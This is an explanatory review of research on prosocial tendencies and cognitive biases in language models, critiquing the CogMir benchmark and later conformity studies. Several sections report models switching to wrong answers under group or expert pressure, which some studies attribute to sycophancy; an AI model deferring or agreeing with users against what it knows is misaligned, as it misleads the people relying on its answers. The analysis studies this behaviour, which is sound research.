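# Prosocial tendencies and classic cognitive biases in large language models

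## Prosocial choices, cognitive biases and how a chat model is trained

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text. Further training turns them into chat models, which can answer questions and hold a conversation. Researchers have given these models adapted psychology experiments and economic games and compared their answers with those of human participants. Some of the tests measure prosocial choices, which benefit someone else and often leave the chooser worse off. Others measure cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from a stated standard of correct reasoning.

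*Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents CogMir, a set of tests that includes questions on the Ben Franklin effect and the gambler's fallacy. The Ben Franklin effect is people's tendency to like someone more after doing that person a favour. To test for it, the experimenters put the model in a job interview, competing with a stranger for a post as a software engineer, and fix its initial liking for the stranger, for example at 7 on a scale from 1 to 11. The stranger then borrows a pen from the model, and the model rates its liking again. In the other question, the model has to pick A or B, each with a 50% chance of being right, after picking B several times and losing every time. A person who switches to A because A is "due" commits the gambler's fallacy. All seven models tested leaned towards the Ben Franklin effect, and only one showed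 the gambler's fallacy.

A model might treat these questions differently for ordinary reasons. The gambler's question can be solved from the odds given in the prompt, and many textbooks and websites explain the fallacy. There is no correct answer to how much one ought to like a stranger who needs a pen, and a model trained to be agreeable may give higher ratings on any question about liking. The answer formats also differ, since a rating can rise by one point while a choice between A and B either changes or stays the same.

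### What counts as prosocial, and what counts as a bias

Psychologists do not agree on what makes behaviour prosocial, and often do not define it. In *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021) reviewed 273 articles on the subject in four psychology journals and found a definition in only 70. Some definitions require an intention to help, so a private prayer for a friend's health counts. Others require that someone actually benefits, which excludes the prayer but includes flattering one's boss. A few require only that society approves of the behaviour.

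For language models, it is more practical to define prosocial choices by their consequences, because an experimenter can see that a model gave away $40 out of $100 but not whether it meant well. By this definition, a warmer rating of a rival is not a prosocial choice, because nobody gains anything from it. Liu and colleagues define the term by intention and count the Ben Franklin effect as prosocial because it fosters friendly relations. But a model could rate its rival at 9 and still keep all the money, so a test of liking cannot replace a test of giving. Pfattheicher and colleagues likewise advise researchers who study people to choose a measure that follows from their definition.

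A cognitive bias is a departure from a standard. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky took their standards from probability theory and from expected utility theory, which ranks options by the value of their outcomes weighted by probability. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, give the example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more probable than one of those events alone, which is impossible. In the gambler's question, if the draws are independent, the chance of A after any number of losses on B is still 0.5, so a model that puts it at 0.7 is wrong by 0.2. Switching to A does no harm, because at equal odds the two bets are equally good. The mistake is believing that A has become more likely, and to detect it a tester has to ask for the probability or read the explanation.

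There is no such number for social judgements. Hahn and Harris point out that if one person finds another friendly, it is hard to say what the true value would be. Many social psychologists got round this problem by building the standard into the experiment. In a well-known 1967 study, participants read essays in favour of Fidel Castro by writers who had not chosen their side, and still took the essays as a sign of what the writers believed. The lack of choice was supposed to make the essays uninformative, so any influence they had counted as error.

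Tests of language models use the same method. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) defines bias as a shift in the answer caused by a feature of the prompt that is irrelevant to the decision, regardless of how good either answer is on its own. This definition works well for an anchor, an arbitrary number placed in a question, but less well for a favour. Someone who politely borrows a pen shows a little of their character, so it may be reasonable to like them slightly more. Calling that result a bias therefore requires first arguing that the favour should not matter.

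### How developers train a chat model

Developers train a chat model in stages, and a tendency can enter, grow or disappear at any of them.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) at each position in a huge body of text. Training reduces the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process for an open family of models, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material chosen to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge. If people often write about coming to like someone they have helped, or about betting on a number they think is due, a base model will learn to continue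 such stories. It will also learn the textbook passages that explain the gambler's mistake. The Olmo 3 base model is an imperfect baseline for studying the effects of later training, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in midtraining, so it had already been trained on text in the style of an assistant.

Everything after this is post-training, which usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, on pairs of a request and a good response. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, explains that the loss leaves out the tokens of the request, so the model learns only from the response. Instruction tuning does not affect bias the same way in every model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured belief bias, in which a conclusion's believability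 influences whether an argument is judged valid. On one version of the test, scored from −1 to 1, T5's score went from −0.03 to 0.50 after fine-tuning, while OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32.

Developers train chat models on human preferences using comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which response people prefer, then adjust the chat model to earn a high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and fine-tunes the chat model on the pairs themselves, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that raters' errors become part of the reward model and that the trained model may reproduce or even amplify them. Raters also like agreement, and according to *Making Bias Non-Predictive*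 (2026), standard RLHF often makes models more inclined to follow a majority or an authority.

In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) found a preference that emerged at this stage. Models were given an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, and the experiment measured the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. The right answer is 50% for each. The 400 items varied the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, so that a bias toward the word "heads" would cancel out. The OLMo base model and the instruction-tuned model both treated the coin as roughly fair. After DPO, the Instruct version put clearly more probability on whichever side led to the harmless task. The Think version went through the same sequence of stages but did not develop this bias.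 Its preference data ranked the quality of reasoning, whereas the Instruct data ranked chat responses, so the content of the comparisons probably mattered more than the method. The result also shows that a social tendency can cause an error about chance, since a preference for harmless tasks led the model to assign the wrong probabilities to a coin flip.

Training for reasoning teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a rule-based checker replaces the reward model and marks answers, such as solutions to math problems, right or wrong. This might remove errors that have a checkable answer, such as the gambler's fallacy, but it might also reduce generosity, which the checker does not reward. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a public goods game, in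 which each of four players either keeps an endowment or puts it into a pot that the experimenters double and split equally. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 20. The two models may differ in other ways, but GPT-4o's rate fell to 33% when Li and Shirado made it work through fifteen steps first, which suggests that deliberation can lower cooperation without any new training.

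Later results are more mixed. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning models including Claude 4.6 and GPT 5.2 cooperated or not depending mainly on their partner's reputation and strategy, so they were not simply selfish. Kraishan compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts in four model families and found no reduction in the classic biases. The reasoning models were more biased by 0.031 on average, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

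### Bias rate and bias score

Liu and colleagues report a bias rate, M/N, where M is the number of answers an evaluator judges to show the bias and N is the total number of answers. If the model is asked each of q questions p times, N = p × q.

The rate leaves out what the model would have answered anyway. To learn that, a tester needs a control condition, the same prompt with the biasing element removed. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, wrote such pairs for 30 biases. In their anchoring test a manager decides what percentage of a budget to allocate, and the treatment prompt differs only in asking beforehand whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 87%. The bias score is the difference between the answers to the two prompts, scaled to run from −1 to 1. In Kraishan's version, for a scale with n options:

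bias score = k × (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1)

Here k is +1 or −1, whichever makes a positive score mean a shift in the direction known from people.

Suppose a tester writes 10 versions of the interview question and puts each to a model 10 times, for N = 100 answers. Every prompt sets the starting level at 6, and any higher rating counts as biased. After the favour, 90 answers are 8 and 10 are 6, so the bias rate is 90% and the mean rating is 7.8. The tester then removes the pen from the prompts and asks again as a control. If the model still answers 8 in 90 cases and 6 in the other 10, the control mean is also 7.8, and the bias score is (7.8 − 7.8)/10 = 0. The model raises its rating when asked to rate again, with or without the favour. If all the control answers had stayed at 6, the score would have been (7.8 − 6.0)/10 = 0.18, and the bias rate would still have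 been 90%. CogMir has a control group for the interview question but only an experimental prompt for the gambler's question.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable because the papers scale them differently. Malberg and colleagues usually divide the difference between the two answers by the larger answer. A move from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale scores 0.50 by their method and 0.33 by Kraishan's.

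Random answers can also look like bias. A model that picked A or B by chance would "switch" half the time in the gambler's question, giving a bias rate of 50% even though no belief about luck was involved. The bias score is less misleading here, as long as the tester keeps its sign. Malberg and colleagues ran a program that chose options at random, and its average score on each bias was close to zero. With the signs dropped, its average was 0.54, higher than that of any real model they tested. An average near zero can also hide shifts in opposite directions across scenarios, so it helps to check each scenario separately.

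### Four explanations for the same answers

Suppose a model gets a clear positive bias score on the interview question but shows no bias on a properly controlled gambler's question. At least four explanations would fit, and they predict different results in further tests.

The model may have picked up the pattern from human text. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists pretraining data as one source of cognitive biases, since people's errors show up in what they write. If so, the base model should already show the same tendency, and chat models that share a base should resemble each other.

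If post-training is the source, the base model should show little of the tendency, which should then increase sharply at some later stage, as it did with Nguyen's coin. Human text and post-training can both be partly responsible. Itzhak and colleagues distinguish the latent bias a model acquires in pretraining, which fine-tuning can reveal, from the bias observed in its answers. A base model that scores zero is therefore only weak evidence against the view that the tendency came from human text.

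The model may also recognise the experiments, since the Ben Franklin effect and the gambler's fallacy both have textbook entries. Recognition alone could lead it to answer the interview question with the human-like reaction that the textbook describes, and the gambler's question with the correct answer printed beside the fallacy. Li and Shirado had a related concern and did not tell their models that a game would repeat, because the models might have trained on the literature about how to play it. Researchers can address the problem of recognition by comparing named and blind conditions, meaning prompts that do or do not tell the model which psychology experiment it is in, and by disguising the story so that it no longer resembles the original.

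Finally, the model may be making sensible use of the only information it has. The interview prompt contains a rival, a starting level, one event and a request for a new rating. A person given this prompt might well infer from the request for a new rating that the event was meant to matter. Hahn and Harris report the same objection to experiments on people, where some apparent errors may arise because participants understand the task differently from the experimenter. A tester can check for this by replacing the favour with an event of no social meaning, such as the rival looking at a clock, or by surrounding the favour with other details about the rival. If the rating changes as much after the clock event as after the favour, the model is responding to the fact that something happened rather than to the favour in particular.

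## The CogMir study and its split between social and non-social biases

Liu and colleagues posted the CogMir study in May 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They reported that language models behave much like people on five biases the researchers call "pro-social", and unlike people on two others. They tested seven models from 2023 and early 2024: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, Gemini 1.0 Pro from Google, and Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Medium from the French company Mistral. Developers have since replaced all seven, so CogMir's scores do not describe current models.

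### How the tests work

Each prompt combines fixed text, modelled on a published experiment, with slots for details such as a job interview or a borrowed pen. The experimenters filled most slots from lists that GPT-4 and similar models wrote and people checked. They ran every model at temperature 1, so each model drew its answers at random according to its own probabilities and could give different answers to the same question.

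CogMir used no human volunteers. When it puts a model in a room with seven other people, each person is a line of text. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour, objects that such a design contains no interaction, because a single model reacts to answers the experimenter fixed in advance. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) defend the practice in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. They argue that a model receives other agents' answers as text either way, so it cannot tell a live peer from a scripted one, and that a script keeps the pressure the same in every trial. This defence works for measuring how one model responds to a group, but it doesn't extend to claims about how a group of models would behave, since live peers also influence each other.

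The tests reuse two sets of multiple-choice questions. The 100 "known" questions are easy, such as what colour a banana is, and every tested model had answered each one correctly in all 50 trials. The 100 "unknown" questions are mostly about the future, such as the weather in Brooklyn on 25 March 2027 or the price of Bitcoin in 2030.

The pro-social group contains the herd effect (following a majority), the authority effect (deferring to a superior), the Ben Franklin effect, confirmation bias (favouring information that fits an existing belief) and the halo effect (letting one good impression colour other judgements). Outside it are the gambler's fallacy and the rumour chain effect, in which a message changes as people pass it on. For four of the seven, the experimenters used a single survey question and reported these bias rates, in percent:

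| Model | Ben Franklin effect | Confirmation bias | Halo effect | Gambler's fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.6 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.5 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Medium | 89.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 87.6 | 98.9 | 78.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79.5 | 99.8 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 83.2 | 99.7 | 94.9 | 0.0 |

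The claimed split is mainly a contrast between the first three columns and the last. The two clear exceptions are GPT-3.5 on the gambler's fallacy and Claude 3 Opus on the halo effect. The confirmation scores are too close to 100% to distinguish the models.

### Following a group, an expert or a rumour

The herd test adapts an experiment that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1951. Volunteers had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. In CogMir, the model answers last, after seven or 49 scripted participants. In some versions, one of the seven chooses the other option or says "do not know". Each condition has 100 questions, each asked ten times. The table shows the percentage of times the models gave the majority's answer when the group had seven members.

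| Model | Known, all seven agree | Known, one picks the other option | Unknown, all seven agree | Unknown, one picks the other option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 58.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0 | 36.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.9 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Claude 2.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 30.5 |
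| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 7.0 | 19.1 | 31.2 | 92.9 |

Against a unanimous group, the models followed the majority on average 2% of the time on known questions and 33% on unknown ones. On the unknown questions, two models almost always followed the majority, four almost never did, and only Gemini was close to the average. Increasing the group from seven to 49 made little difference, except that Claude 3 Opus's rate on unknown questions rose from 0.5% to 31.3%.

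A dissenter usually made the models more likely to follow the majority. In Asch's experiment it had the opposite effect. Soffer and colleagues report that conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5% when one other participant gave the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that a unanimous group looked staged to the models, while a little disagreement made the majority seem sincere. This is possible, but Mixtral's jump from 0% to 100% after a change to one line in seven also raises doubts about the measure. One of the unknown questions asks whether China will win the World Cup in 2060, and option B is "no". That is by far the better guess, since football's four-year schedule puts no World Cup in that year. In the sample prompts the group chooses B, so a model with a score of zero never gave that answer. It may have avoided whatever the group said or declined to answer, and the bias rate does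 not distinguish the two.

The unknown questions also lack a control condition. Six of the nine printed in the paper have "no" as option B, so a model that forecasts cautiously could match the group without being influenced by it. On the known questions, the correct answer is always A, so a general preference for the first option would look like independence from the group.

To test the authority effect, CogMir has a character introduce itself as the model's superior, such as its teacher, and as an expert on the subject, then confirm that the answer is B. Most models yielded to this character more than to the group, on both known and unknown questions. Liu and colleagues interpret the result as sensitivity to social status, but the prompt gives the teacher both rank and expertise, and an expert's word is evidence about the answer. A prompt in which the superior knows nothing about the subject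 would test the effect of rank alone.

In the rumour test, fifteen copies of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 passed a short story down a line. People in such chains tend to shorten the story, whereas the models made it longer. Estimates of how often the meaning changed varied with the method of judging. For GPT-3.5, language models acting as judges found a change in 37% of messages, human judges in 45.5%, and a program that scores similarity of meaning in 76%. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.07%, 9.5% and 0%. Liu and colleagues conclude that models pass on information more accurately than people do, though with some distortion.

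That accuracy came partly from the instructions, which told each agent to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". *The PIMMUR Principles* reports a rerun with GPT-3.5 on 20 of the stories, in which deleting that phrase made the messages drift from the original significantly faster. The drift did not differ significantly (p = 0.079) from that of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible. So, at least for GPT-3.5, some of the difference CogMir reports between models and people on this task arose because the participants had different goals.

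### From hallucination to "social intelligence"

Liu and colleagues also offer a theory of why language models would share people's social biases, based on the models' tendency to hallucinate, or produce false statements. They argue that human biases come mostly from heuristics, mental shortcuts that allow quick decisions on limited information. Language models also use a shortcut, because they answer largely by matching familiar patterns, and this causes systematic hallucination. The researchers infer that hallucination in models mirrors cognitive bias in people.

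Liu and colleagues then draw on the view of evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that the human mind may often be "better than rational". On this view, biases persisted because they helped people handle a complicated social world. Liu and colleagues also cite computer simulations and game theory research in which biases promote cooperation and communication. They define social intelligence as the ability to get along with others, and conclude that language models' irrational behaviour is a sign of it.

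The first half of this argument is weak, because two processes can both be shortcuts and still produce different errors. The argument also fails to predict the split. The gambler's fallacy is a classic product of a human shortcut, so models that inherit such shortcuts from human text should commit it, but six of the seven did not. The theory needs another reason why social biases would carry over and this one would not. The study also did not measure hallucination separately to check whether the models that hallucinate more are more biased.

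The second half goes further than the evolutionary story supports. If a bias helped our ancestors cooperate, that explains why people have it, but a model can reproduce the bias from text without gaining the ability it once served. Training on human preferences, which rewards agreeable answers, would be a closer parallel to natural selection. But that explanation would rest on post-training and wouldn't involve hallucination.

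*CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025), a later paper that shares two authors with CogMir, takes a more cautious position. It uses eight classic experiments to measure authority, bandwagon, confirmation and framing effects. It defines a bias purely by the pattern of answers, and says that a match with human behaviour does not imply that the model represents the human bias internally.

Most of the limitations listed in the CogMir paper concern coverage. CogMir cannot test nonverbal behaviour, such as contagious yawning, it includes only seven biases, and its question sets need to grow. The paper also acknowledges that many classic experiments lack quantitative boundaries, which makes it hard to set a benchmark for models, and that its measures may not be the best ones.

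### What the split really sorts

The study defines a pro-social bias as one that leads people to act in ways that others see as helpful, cooperative or altruistic. Confirmation bias does not fit this definition. In the test, a model that believes a water cup is worth $1,000 chooses between offers of $50 and $250, and nobody benefits from either choice. Liu and colleagues classify the effect as "self-validation" and do not explain how it helps others. The closest they come is citing a simulation study by Vogrin and colleagues in support of the general claim that biases foster cooperation. According to that study's title, confirmation bias improves signal detection. The confirmation score still counts towards each model's overall prosociality, so a model that overvalues the cup is rated as more pro-social. The rumour chain is outside the pro-social group, although it is the only test in which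 several models communicate.

Another way to sort the tests is by whether the model can work out the answer from the prompt or from what it knows. The table sorts the multiple-choice and rating tests this way. Its herd scores are for a unanimous group of seven.

| | The model can determine the answer | The model cannot determine the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Other people bear on the answer | Herd effect, known questions: 0–7% | Herd effect, unknown questions: 0–99.9%; Ben Franklin effect: 66–89.7%; halo effect: 4.3–100% |
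| Other people do not bear on it | Gambler's fallacy: 0% in six models, 93.3% in GPT-3.5 | Confirmation bias: 98.9–100% |

Except for GPT-3.5, every score in the left-hand column is low, whether or not other people are involved, and most scores in the right-hand column are high. Uncertainty therefore explains these results at least as well as sociality does, and it explains the herd effect better, because the group is equally social in both columns. The comparison is rough, since the prompts and scoring differ between tests. Uncertainty also doesn't explain everything, because four models hardly ever followed a unanimous group on questions about the future.

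Following a group can also be the right choice. Suppose seven people judge independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, and the model has no idea whether A or B is correct. If all seven say B, the odds in favour of B are (0.6/0.4)⁷, or about 17 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. Choosing B every time is then the most accurate strategy, but it would produce a bias rate of 100%. If the model instead starts out 99.9% sure of A, the same seven answers raise the probability of B to only about 2%, and it should never switch. GPT-4's bias rates of 99.9% on unknown questions and 0% on known ones almost exactly match the most accurate strategy in these two cases.

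The scripted participants may know nothing about the weather in 2027, in which case their answers are no reason to choose B, but choosing it does no harm. The sample conversations in the study suggest that GPT-4 treated the group as a source of information. After changing its forecast for New York to match the others, it wrote that "majority consensus might indicate shared knowledge or insight". Claude 3, told that everyone else thought a banana was red, replied that "group consensus does not override objective reality". A model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what produced its answer, but these two fit the account based on uncertainty.

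### How closely the models matched people

Liu and colleagues describe the models as highly consistent with humans on the five pro-social effects. The main human figure behind this comparison is the 36% conformity rate they attribute to Asch, which they use as a threshold. Other accounts of Asch's experiment give slightly lower figures. Soffer and colleagues put the rate at about 32%, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives an error rate of 33.3% with a majority of three, the size at which the effect reached full strength. According to the CogMir paper, the effect levelled off at a majority of five.

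Which model score is compared with the human one matters more than these discrepancies. Asch's volunteers could see which line was correct, so the matching condition in CogMir is a unanimous group on known questions. The models' average score there was 2% and the highest was 7%, so they conformed far less than people did. Liu and colleagues instead average over all conditions. The mean of their 56 herd scores is still about 28%, below their own threshold, and most of it comes from the unknown questions.

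CogMir also says that people conform only slightly more when they are unsure, and treats the models' sensitivity to certainty as a difference from humans. But Soffer and colleagues note that Asch later found that conformity rose as the lines became harder to tell apart. The models may therefore have been more like humans in this respect than CogMir suggests.

The study gives no human baseline for the other four pro-social effects. Without knowing how many people would raise their rating in the Ben Franklin situation, we can't say that GPT-4's 87.6% is close to human behaviour. "Consistent" here means at most that models and people lean in the same direction, and in the dissenter case they lean in opposite directions.

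### Conformity in newer models

Later studies of conformity have tested whether uncertainty drives the herd effect, using different tasks from CogMir's and better controls.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences, such as one about a plain-looking soup that was surprisingly good, 100 times per sentence to show which words it tended to use. It then chose between candidate words, first alone and later after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often when alone. The study measured conformity as the share of trials in which the model picked that word with the group present, minus the share when alone.

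With ten participants, the models moved 49 percentage points towards a word they sometimes wrote themselves. They moved 30 points towards a word they had never written but that was close in meaning to their favourite, and not at all towards one that was far from it. If the group's influence were purely social, the models should also have moved somewhat towards the distant words. When the group's word was one they sometimes wrote themselves, all six models conformed, by between 33 points (Claude Opus 5.5) and 73 points (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The experiment used only ten short sentences, but it has the control condition that CogMir's unknown questions lack, and the effect clearly persists in current models.

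Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured uncertainty directly. They put each question to a model up to 100 times and computed the entropy of its answers:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where p(a) is the share of the samples that gave answer a. H is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if they are evenly divided between two options. The experimenters then suggested a new, wrong option and asked the model to keep its answer or switch. On economics questions, the seven models switched 10.1% of the time on average when H was 0 and 37.6% when it was higher. For GPT-5.4 the rates were 5.5% and 21.9%. On medical diagnosis, however, GPT-5.4 went only from 16.6% to 18.1%, and the average across models was already 29% when H was 0. A good deal of yielding therefore happens without any measurable uncertainty. Guo and colleagues attribute it to sycophancy, a learned tendency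 to agree with the user, although they did not compare base models with chat models to confirm where it comes from.

They also varied who made the suggestion. Models generally yielded more when the prompt attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists, so the authority effect persists in models newer than those CogMir tested. In GPT-5.4, the expert wording changed how switching rose with uncertainty but not how often the model switched when it was certain. This would be expected if the model treated the expert mainly as a source of information.

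The best evidence for a social component comes from Soffer and colleagues, who tested twelve open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly on its own, then showed it wrong answers from seven other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials, most often on the kinds of task they found hardest, which again points to uncertainty. In another condition, the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue" and labelled the seven participants as blue or green. Conformity was 16.4% when the others were blue and 4.2% when they were green. The colours don't indicate who is likely to be right, so a difference in uncertainty cannot explain the gap. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the gap narrowed, with conformity at 8.0% for blue and 4.8% for green.

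These results suggest that uncertainty explains much of the herd effect that CogMir attributed to sociality, and that a smaller part depends on who the others are. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of seven classic experiments, likewise found one effect that appeared wherever a model lacked the relevant knowledge and nowhere else. Some other effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment.

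### A two-by-two design

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with a group. In the terms that *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) takes from Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, informational influence means treating others' answers as evidence, and normative influence means wanting acceptance or fearing rejection. To separate them, a tester has to vary the social content of a prompt and the certainty of the answer independently. One way is to ask which of two boxes is heavier:

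| | Labels read 48 kg and 84 kg | Labels are blank |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people report | All seven say the 48 kg box is heavier | All seven say the left box is heavier |
| Seven scales report | All seven show the 48 kg box as heavier | All seven show the left box as heavier |

The prompt should say that the labels are accurate and that people and scales are equally reliable, for instance right 60% of the time and independent of each other. Both rows then carry the same information. Each cell also needs a control condition with no reports at all, and its score is the share of answers naming the reported box minus the share in the control. With P for people, S for scales, k for known weights and u for unknown ones:

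social effect = [(P_k − S_k) + (P_u − S_u)] / 2

uncertainty effect = [(P_u − P_k) + (S_u − S_k)] / 2

Suppose a model scores 0.45 for people and 0.40 for scales when the labels are blank, and 0.02 and 0.00 when they are readable. The social effect is the average difference between people and scales, (0.02 + 0.05)/2 = 0.035. The uncertainty effect is the average difference between blank and readable labels, (0.43 + 0.40)/2 = 0.415. This model therefore mostly follows information, whatever its source. If the social explanation of CogMir's results were right, the scores for people would be well above those for scales. A gap between people and scales that appeared only with blank labels would mean that social influence depends on uncertainty.

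When the reports are 60% reliable, following them on blank boxes is correct, so a high score there is not a bias. To measure bias strictly, the tester can add a version in which the people guess by tossing coins and the scales show random results, so that no shift is justified in any cell.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) uses a related method in which the group's evidence and the model's private evidence cancel out exactly, leaving each option 50% likely. Models favoured their private evidence in an investment task and a medical task, where uncertainty was low or moderate. They leaned towards the group only in a legal task with high uncertainty. This hints that the two factors interact, although the tasks differed in subject as well as uncertainty.

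A tester can extend the design to CogMir's other effects, but changing the uncertainty may also change the right answer. Without the stated odds in the gambler's question, a run of losses on B becomes evidence that A wins more often. If every possible win rate for A was equally likely at the start, the chance that A wins next after n losses on B is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five losses. Switching to A is then sensible, and a tester who scored it as the gambler's fallacy would mark a correct answer as a bias.

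## Testing a model for the Ben Franklin effect

All seven models in CogMir scored between 66% and 90% on the Ben Franklin effect, which looks like a strong result. Interpreting it requires knowing what psychologists found in people and exactly what Liu and colleagues asked the models.

### The effect in people

Effectiviology's *The Benjamin Franklin Effect* retells the story from Franklin's autobiography that gave the effect its name. Franklin heard that a rival legislator who disliked him owned a rare book, so he wrote to ask if he could borrow it for a few days. He returned it a week later with a note saying how much he had liked it. The next time they met, the rival was civil and willing to help in other matters, and the two became friends. Franklin took this to confirm an old maxim that someone who has done you one kindness will be readier to do you another than someone you have helped.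 But Franklin also sent thanks and praise, so the loan itself may not have won the man over.

Jon Jecker and David Landy tested the idea in an experiment published in 1969. Students won money in an intellectual contest. The researcher then asked a third of them to return it, explaining that he had used his own funds and was running short. A secretary asked another third to return it because the psychology department was low on funds. Nobody asked the rest. All the students then rated how much they liked the researcher. According to Changing Minds' *Ben Franklin effect*, the students he had asked liked him most, those nobody had asked came next, and those the secretary had asked liked him least.

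The students whom the secretary asked for their winnings ended up liking the researcher less, so such a request does not raise liking by itself. A plain comparison of favour and no favour could not have shown this. However, the researcher asked in person and stood to benefit himself, while the secretary asked on behalf of an institution, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

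Later experiments gave similar results. Futility Closet's *The Ben Franklin Effect* (2018) describes one by John Schopler and John Compere in which students taught some learners with encouragement and others with insults and criticism. The students rated the learners they had encouraged as more likeable. This shows that treating someone well or badly can change how much one likes them, although encouragement during a lesson is not quite a favour. In another experiment, closer to Jecker and Landy's, participants solved puzzles next to a partner who secretly worked for the researchers and asked some of them for help. Effectiviology reports that everyone who was asked agreed, and that they later felt more positively about the partner than participants who were not asked.

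Jecker and Landy explained the effect by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Helping a friend, or someone likely to return the favour, needs no further justification. Helping a stranger or someone you dislike does need justification, which people can provide by deciding that the person deserved the help. Self-perception theory, which doesn't involve discomfort, holds that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, so someone who has just helped a stranger concludes that they must like the stranger. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, a paper on how avatars influence the people who use them, notes that psychologists introduced the two theories as rivals but later accepted that they explain slightly different cases. Self-perception better explains cases where attitudes are vague, while dissonance better explains those where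 belief and action clearly clash.

The request itself may also matter, because being asked for help can make a person feel respected. The psychologist Yu Niiya, who reproduced the effect with Japanese and American participants, suggests that people take the request as an attempt to be friendly and respond in kind. That would explain why a request through a secretary did not make people like the researcher more.

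These explanations make different predictions, which a tester can check by adding conditions. If dissonance is responsible, the effect should be largest when the helper dislikes the other person, gives up something valuable and has a real choice. If the request is responsible, being asked should raise the person's liking for the requester even when somebody else helps.

### Who does the favour for whom

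The Ben Franklin effect is easy to confuse with gratitude, which means liking someone who has helped you and takes no special theory to explain. In *How Does the Effort Spent to Hold a Door Affect Verbal Thanks* (Fox, Araujo and colleagues, 2015), a stranger held a door for people with or without visible effort, and later dropped some pens. People who saw the effort were more likely to say thank you and to help pick up the pens.

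The direction of the favour matters even more for a language model. Stories and etiquette guides are full of people warming to those who help them, so a model could learn gratitude from almost any large collection of text. Gratitude is also reasonable, because a rival who lends you a pen before an interview gives you much more evidence of their kindness than one who borrows yours.

CogMir's materials are inconsistent about the direction:

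| Part of the CogMir paper | What happens | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step procedure | The model lends the other candidate a pen | Ben Franklin effect |
| Simulation prompt | The competitor borrows a pen from the model | Ben Franklin effect |
| Survey prompt | The competitor, speaking as "I", performs the action | Depends on the action |
| Main description of the experiment | The model rates the "favor-giver" | Gratitude, if the giver is the other person |
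| Explanation printed above the prompts | Someone helps us, and we justify having accepted | Gratitude |

The reported scores come from the survey prompt, the one that is ambiguous about who helps whom. Its template has the competitor say "I [ACTION]" and then ask how much the model likes "me". If the action is borrowing a tissue, an example from the dataset of actions, the model does the favour. But the examples listed specifically for the Ben Franklin test are lending a pen, sharing notes and encouraging a nervous candidate. In the survey template, the competitor does these favours for the model. Liu and colleagues do not report how many prompts had the model give help and how many had it receive help, so the scores may measure the Ben Franklin effect, gratitude or a mixture of the two.

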